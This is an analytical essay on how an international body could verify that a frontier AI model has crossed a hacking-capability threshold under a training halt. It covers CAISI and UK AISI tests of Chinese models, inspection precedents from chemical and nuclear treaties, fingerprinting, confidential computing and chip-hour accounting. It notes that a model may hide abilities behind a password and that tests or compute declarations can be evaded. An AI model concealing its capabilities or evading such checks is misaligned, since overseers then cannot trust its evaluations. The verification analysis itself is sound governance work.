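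RUSI contrasts the EU's published legal powers with the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409. Publication makes the European system easier for a company to plan for and for a rival to copy. However, the system has limits that matter for a halt. The AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military or national-security purposes, so it almost certainly would not cover Claude Gov. It may also not cover a model that a company uses only internally, since most of the duties begin when the company puts the model on the European market.

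The EU's right to examine models is also a right against the developer, and it does not bind the US government. The AI Act can override a company's wish to keep a trade secret, but not a government's ban on disclosure. Suppose the AI Office asked for the training code of an American hacking model, and the US Commerce Department responded by sending the developer a letter requiring an export licence. The developer would face a European fine if it refused the AI Office's request and American criminal penalties if it complied without a licence, and it would surely obey the US government first.

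Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. CAISI's duties, as NIST describes them, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Both statements concern regulation in general, so they do not show how Washington would respond to a narrow request to test one dangerous model. An EU official who made such a request would still expect resistance.

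### American tests of Chinese models

Once a Chinese model's weights are public, CAISI can run the model on its own machines, retrain it and keep it indefinitely. Three assessments from 2026 show some of what it has found.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from Zhipu. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Moonshot model, was the first separate assessment of a Chinese model that UK AISI published.

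| Chinese model | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the leading US models |
| GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | Overall, similar to an OpenAI model from December 2025; in hacking, similar to an Anthropic model from February 2026 |
| Kimi K3, released in July 2026 | Well behind the best US models in hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

The Kimi K3 test is the closest published example of the capability finding in the halt example, because it checked whether a model could attack a network by itself. The testers built a simulated company network with about 20 computers and gave the model a way in. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never took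 full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, a tester who stopped after five attempts would have had a 59% chance of seeing no success (0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59). An international body would need to agree beforehand how many attempts to make and how much computing to allow, or each side could choose the numbers that suited it.

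Even the successful attempt would not show whether Kimi K3 had crossed the threshold in the example. The threshold concerns a well-defended network, but the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was deliberately built with a route through it. The two institutes concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone gave it initial access. They also called the results preliminary, because the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. They published the results a week after the model came out, before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

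Chinese developers have reason to distrust CAISI. Its mandate includes assessing the international competition in AI and ensuring American dominance of technical standards, so it has an interest in finding Chinese models backward or unsafe. DeepSeek's own technical report gave V4 Pro better results than CAISI's tests did. Keeping some of those tests private stops developers from training their models on the questions, but it also stops DeepSeek from checking the score. However, CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the best open-weight model available, which is hard to dismiss as propaganda.

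Politics can delay the results as well. The former official writing in Just Security recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the findings then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The former official recommends regular joint tests with allies, partly because Beijing would find it harder to dismiss those as American protectionism. Tests that included a country friendly to China would be even harder to dismiss, though the essay doesn't suggest them.

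American testers can also examine Chinese models in more depth than Chinese testers can examine American ones. They can study the weights of any model a Chinese company publishes, while a Chinese institute could at most send questions to Claude or GPT as a customer. Beijing has never formally agreed to let Americans inspect its models. Americans have this access because publishing weights is part of the Chinese companies' business strategy, and they would not have it for any model that the companies or their government decided to keep closed.

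### What the two governments have said about international inspection

Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The staff moving from CAISI will report to him and one other official, so a request for international testing might well go to him.

China has been much more supportive of international institutions. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported discussions at the United Nations about creating a body to govern AI, and China has since proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. But the 2023 initiative also stresses national sovereignty, and neither proposal offers foreign inspectors access to a Chinese company. China risks little by supporting a new institution while nobody suggests that its staff should read DeepSeek's training code.

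The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts review existing research and write an annual report. They cannot require companies to give them anything, and their remit excludes military uses. The United States still voted against appointing them. It belongs to a network of ten governments, including Britain but not China, that share testing methods. That network has no right to company data either.

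The two governments have made more progress with each other than through international bodies. The Cairo Review reports that a dialogue on governing frontier models was under discussion at the Beijing summit in May 2026, mainly because of Anthropic's Mythos model. In September the two sides announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). In its account of the meeting, China said that AI should always stay under human control.

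US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement after the talks included that agreement. During the year, neither government announced a capability level at which training would stop, or a right for either side to examine the other's developers. An incident channel could still help with a halt, because a government that reported a break-in by one of its models would share some of the evidence an inspector would want, although it would choose what to send.

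Neither government has had to respond to a detailed request to admit inspectors to a named developer, under agreed limits and with equal access in return, so these positions are not answers to such a request. Kratsios objected to centralised control by international bodies. That objection leaves room for a bilateral arrangement in which American inspectors visit Chinese companies and Chinese inspectors visit American ones. His colleagues might object to that for other reasons, since the administration cut off even allied users in June.

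The audit agreement, which China accepted under heavy pressure, is still the best evidence that it might admit foreign inspectors. Its enthusiasm for an AI organisation that it would help to design is much weaker evidence that it would let Americans into Zhipu or Moonshot. Both governments' recent conduct suggests that they would refuse inspection at first, though neither has yet faced that choice while believing that the other's next model might be able to break into its networks.

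## Ways to reach a finding without handing over the secrets

A government that would never give foreigners its best developer's files might still let an international body check one narrow fact about them. Arms inspectors have long accepted limits on what they see, keep and report so that wary governments will let them in. More recently, researchers have proposed technical checks that could confirm a fact about an AI model without revealing its weights. These methods become harder to use when the secret belongs to a state.

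### Confidentiality rules inside the body

The most direct method is to give the inspecting body the secret and rely on it to keep quiet. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson (2020) argue that international organisations get more sensitive information and more cooperation when they can reliably keep that information secret.

Carnegie and Carson's theory starts with a government that has evidence of a violation but would do itself harm by publishing it. Publishing an intercepted call will lead the other side to change its phones, and publishing a company's accounts will let competitors read them. The government could publish only its conclusion, but other countries know that it has a stake in the dispute and can't check the claim. Carnegie and Carson therefore want an international organisation to work like a "bank vault". Its experts would read the evidence in private, compare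 it with other sources and publish a conclusion without the sensitive details.

The most relevant evidence concerns nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), a chapter of the book, finds that after the IAEA strengthened its protection of secrets, governments shared more intelligence with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The reforms followed the end of the Cold War, when much else in nuclear politics was changing, so better secrecy may not explain all of the improvement. Officials at the organisations studied in the book also said that leaks were rare, though one admitted that members expected a few states known for hacking to get into some of the organisation's systems. Those states would be the main worry for a body holding an AI developer's files.

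Confidentiality mostly encourages governments to submit evidence against their rivals. As Carnegie and Carson stress, governments have little reason to submit evidence against themselves, and outsiders may not know what a government is holding back. In the halt example, China might give the body an intercepted message suggesting that the American model had broken into a well-defended test network, because the body would hide how China got it. The United States might submit test results that cleared the model, but it would gain nothing by submitting results that put the model over the threshold. The body could use the Chinese tip to decide what to ask for, but it would need another way to get it.

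The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, has detailed secrecy rules. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits inspectors to the information they need and forbids them to record anything unrelated that they happen to notice. Staff see confidential material only if their work requires it, and the country concerned is told at least 30 days before an employee gets access. Photographs and plans can stay in a locked cabinet at the factory. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, and the director-general can waive the legal immunity of anyone who commits a serious breach.

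These rules would suit an AI company's incident reports and test transcripts, which inspectors could read on the premises and leave there. They would protect training methods less well. Nobody can memorise a model's weights, but a valuable idea about training might fit in a paragraph, and an inspector could remember it even if the document stayed locked up. If the idea were a state secret, the threat of punishment would do little to reassure the US government, because American prosecutors couldn't reach an inspector who took it home to Beijing.

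### Managed access and the right to refuse

Managed access keeps some secrets from the inspectors themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for it in challenge inspections, in which one member asks the OPCW to search a suspicious site in another member's territory. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reserves these inspections for specially designated inspectors. The inspected country may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals relevant to the treaty. Inspectors can then find a banned chemical without learning the factory's other recipes. The country must still show that it is complying, so if it denies access to part of the site, it has to offer other evidence. As far as is publicly known, no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so these rules have not been tested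 in a dispute over a serious accusation.

Nuclear inspectors have much more practice. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview from the US government laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that the Almelo enrichment plant in the Netherlands would not let inspectors in, so they could not give any assurance that the plant was keeping to its declared uses.

In November 1980 the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Menzel (1984) reported in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that after two and a half years the participants chose a system of occasional unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls.

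*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes how the visits work. Inspectors enter a hall between 4 and 14 times a year, typically within two hours of notifying the national authorities. They compare the pipes with reference photographs, which stay at the plant under the joint seal of the IAEA and the national regulator. They may also wipe surfaces to check for traces of highly enriched uranium or hold a detector against the pipes. They do not need to see the rotors and bearings, which are among the most closely guarded parts.

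The compromise works because a plant that makes bomb material usually has to rearrange its pipes or leaves traces behind. Inspectors can look for those signs without learning how to build a centrifuge, an idea Brazil also relied on at Resende. A model's hacking ability has no comparable physical sign, because a data centre would look the same whether its model was good or bad at hacking.

The six countries were on friendly terms but still found this hard to negotiate. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, found that disagreements, particularly over access to sensitive areas, had delayed a common approach for more than a decade before the project began. During the project, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make a separate deal for Almelo.

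Some governments also reserve the right to refuse inspections. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the president may deny a Chemical Weapons Convention inspection of any American facility after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The convention gives members no such right, so a refusal could be legal under U.S. law and still break the treaty. If a site's owner objects to a challenge inspection, the government also needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, and a suspicion raised by China, for example, might not persuade an American judge to issue one.

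The Additional Protocol, which the United States signed in 1998, gives the IAEA wider access to American nuclear sites but excludes activities of "direct national security significance". According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the State Department's analysis, the United States alone decides which activities qualify. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 2060.03* (2008) requires officials to use the exclusion whenever managed access would not keep inspectors away from such activities.

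The exclusion does little harm in the nuclear case, because the United States is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and the protocol does not limit its arsenal. Washington accepted inspections largely to reassure countries such as Germany and Japan that their industries would not be at a disadvantage. An AI halt would bind the United States, so the same exclusion would let the president exempt the model that China suspected. The U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities* also keeps nuclear inspectors out of any current or former Energy Department site of direct national security significance. Similar wording in a halt law could keep inspectors out of the data centres planned for the department's Oak Ridge and Savannah River sites.

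### Tests that the host runs for the body

The body could leave the model on the company's machines and send it questions. In the halt example, the company would first choose the version to test and give the inspectors its fingerprint, a short code that a standard formula calculates from the weights. Changing even one weight changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The inspectors would hand over their hacking tasks only after they had the fingerprint. The company's engineers would then run the tasks while the inspectors watched, and the inspectors would leave with the number of successes. The weights, the training code and the details of the model's attacks would stay with the company.

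That order fits a best practice that Harack and colleagues call "transparent infrastructure; secret test content", in which both sides understand the testing equipment but the host does not know the questions in advance.

The body might also need many more attempts than the ten that American and British testers gave Kimi K3. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, it needs 29 attempts if the model succeeds 10% of the time (0.9<sup>29</sup> ≈ 0.05) and 299 if the model succeeds 1% of the time. Even a 1% success rate could be dangerous, because a real attacker may be able to try hundreds of times.

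The body could look for an ability hidden behind a password by giving the company a short training program to run on a copy of the model, followed by more tasks. The inspectors would again see only the scores. But they would have to trust the company's machines, and an engineer could load a weaker model while displaying the fingerprint of the stronger one, without anyone watching the screen noticing.

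The tasks can be sensitive too. The most realistic test of whether a model can break into a well-defended network might use unpatched software flaws, and a government would be unlikely to share any it knew of with a rival's company. The body would probably have to build artificial networks and plant its own flaws in them, which would make the test safer but less convincing.

The company would have to run the test itself, because if the NSA ran it, the government could classify the score, and the inspectors might watch the whole test without getting the result.

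### Technical checks on the model and its training

Better hardware could remove the need to trust the company's machines. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip runs a program without showing the data to whoever operates the machine. The company would supply its encrypted weights, the body would supply its encrypted tasks, and both would approve the testing program beforehand. The chip would release only the score and a signed certificate showing which program and model it had used.

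*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expected minimal versions of this to be available soon, but warned that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Chinese officials might also suspect that chips from Nvidia, an American company that designs many of the leading ones, contain a hidden way to forge the certificates. American officials would suspect the same of chips from Huawei.

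Harack and colleagues therefore propose a mutually verified data centre, whose equipment both sides would examine before using it. It could be fairly small if it only ran tests. But the company would have to send its weights there, and a government that regarded them as a state secret might forbid that even if they were encrypted.

Other checks could reveal whether the company has a second, undeclared model. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking the computing a country declares from searching for computing it has hidden. For a declared data centre, inspectors can add up the hours its chips were available and subtract the hours they can explain.

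Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, and inspectors can verify 95% of the 7.2 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the remaining 360,000 chip-hours are enough for a training run of about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That is half the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. With 100,000 chips, the unverified 5% could include a training run larger than DeepSeek-R1's.

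Inspectors could check the company's explanation by rerunning a sample of its jobs on trusted machines, recording the data passing between chips, or comparing the reported work with the power used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* presents limiting the connections between groups of chips as especially promising. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data that training across many groups requires. Inspectors could check the links without reading any code, much as IAEA inspectors check pipes.

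Few of these checks are ready. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that a state could probably get around the hardware checks until research advanced substantially. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one promising device, a tamper-resistant processor that monitors an existing AI chip, in less than two years. A serious effort begun then might have finished by now, but neither government seems to have announced one. Until such devices exist, physical inspections can often take their place, though inspectors would see more.

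The checks that could start soonest are interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence, all of which depend on people. State secrecy badly weakens the first two because engineers in both countries face penalties for telling foreigners too much. Hardware checks would be most useful where state secrets are involved, because no employee would have to disclose anything, but they need years of work.

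This hardware can confirm that a particular model got a particular score on a test, but not that the test is a good measure of hacking ability.

### Lists of what may stay secret, and a referee

Inspectors and their hosts can settle in advance some of their arguments about which documents the host may withhold. The U.S. Code exempts research, pricing, personnel and patent data, among other things, from inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention unless the convention requires access to them. It also forbids sending samples abroad for analysis.

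An AI agreement could let companies withhold customers' names, the sources of their training data and descriptions of new training methods. It would also need a list of things they could never withhold, such as the model's fingerprint, total chip-hours and the results of agreed tests. Fixing both lists in advance would make it harder for a government to declare something secret only after inspectors had asked for it. Some disputes would remain, because the lists couldn't name training methods that hadn't been invented yet.

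Outsiders often can't tell whether a government is keeping information secret to protect its companies or to hide a violation. Carnegie and Carson describe a trade case in which South Korea refused to reveal its shipbuilders' costs to the European Union, saying that competitors would benefit. The Europeans could not tell whether that was the real reason. A referee whom both sides trusted could have read the figures and told them whether there was a violation.

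The OPCW has a commission for confidentiality disputes, but the OPCW annex limits it to considering breaches that involve both a member state and the organisation. An AI agreement would have to go further and give its referee the power to decide what a country may withhold. The referee could use the criteria in the OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008), which are the damage disclosure could do to a country or company and the advantage it could give someone else.

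The referee could read a disputed trade secret, but a government would probably refuse to show a state secret even to a referee. The referee could then ask for other evidence on the same point, such as an extra test. If the government offered none, the referee would have to record the question as unanswered, and the agreement would have to specify what happened next. If there were no consequence, a government with something to hide would always refuse. If an unanswered question triggered the halt, a country that was falling behind could stop everyone's training by refusing to answer. A better rule might be to suspend only the training of the company concerned until it supplied the evidence.

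### The unreleased model, question by question

In the halt example, the body would need several of these methods, because each answers a different question about the American model.

| Question | Most useful method | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the company's most capable model? | Chip-hour accounts and interviews | The company may have trained another at an undeclared site |
| Did the test use this model? | Fingerprint and confidential computing | Someone may have tampered with the chip |
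| Can it break into a well-defended network? | Unseen tasks that the company runs | The artificial network may be too easy or too hard |
| Is it hiding an ability? | Extra training on a copy; supervised reading of the training code | Inspectors may not think of the right trick |
| Has it already broken into a real network? | Confidential incident reports and tips from other governments | An agency may withhold its own reports |
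| Is a refusal justified? | Agreed lists and a referee | The referee may not see a state secret |

The inspectors would first check the chip accounts to make sure they had the right model, then take its fingerprint and run the tasks. If the model repeatedly broke into a network that both sides had accepted as well defended, the body could issue its finding without reading any training code.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. Suppose the body initially sees a 20% chance that the model is over the threshold, and its tests would catch 80% of such models and never wrongly flag a weaker one. If the tests find nothing, that chance falls to about 5%, or (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8). If the tests would catch only half of such models, it falls to about 11%. Governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept, and Beijing would probably accept less about an American model than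 about a Chinese one.

The number of these protections Washington demanded would depend on who had used the model. If only the company had used it, Washington could approve the whole procedure without releasing a classified file. If the NSA had its own version, the body might clear the commercial model and learn nothing about the NSA's, which could be better at hacking. In its finding, the body should therefore name the version it tested and make no claim about the country's other models.

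### When the finding itself is a secret

Even if the weights, code and transcripts stayed hidden, other countries would learn something about the best American model from the finding. If the model was over the threshold, they would know to repair their networks, and their spies would know which company to steal from. If it was below, they would know they had less to fear. A government might want to keep either result secret, especially if its plans depended on rivals not knowing.

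The body could reveal less by reporting only whether the model passed a threshold of ability, without a score or a description of how it attacked. But if the body could choose among thresholds on a scale with 16 levels, four well-chosen answers would identify the model's level. The agreement should therefore fix one threshold. Regular inspections would still reveal roughly when a country crossed it, to within three months if they were quarterly.

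While every model was below the threshold, the body could publish a single statement covering all the companies it had inspected. If a model reached the threshold, the body could not keep that secret, because everybody would have to stop training. It might try to announce the halt without naming the country responsible, which could work in an agreement with many members. If the only members were the United States and China, a government that knew its own models were below the threshold would know that the other country's model had reached it.

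Refusals would also reveal the answer. If Washington admitted inspectors whenever its models were weak and invoked national security whenever one was strong, Beijing would soon learn that a refusal meant a strong model. To avoid this, the United States would have to admit inspectors every time or sometimes refuse them even when it had nothing to hide, which would make the agreement much less useful.

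A one-word answer may not be convincing enough to start a halt, either. Carnegie and Carson object to governments publishing conclusions without evidence. Their objection applies less strongly to a neutral body, but stopping every frontier developer in two countries would be an enormous step to take on that basis. Both governments would want to know how the model had got into the test network, and China would want to be sure the United States had not staged the result to stop Chinese training. The body could let a few experts from each country read the evidence in a closed room, but Washington would then have to decide whether to let Chinese experts read how its best model attacks a network.
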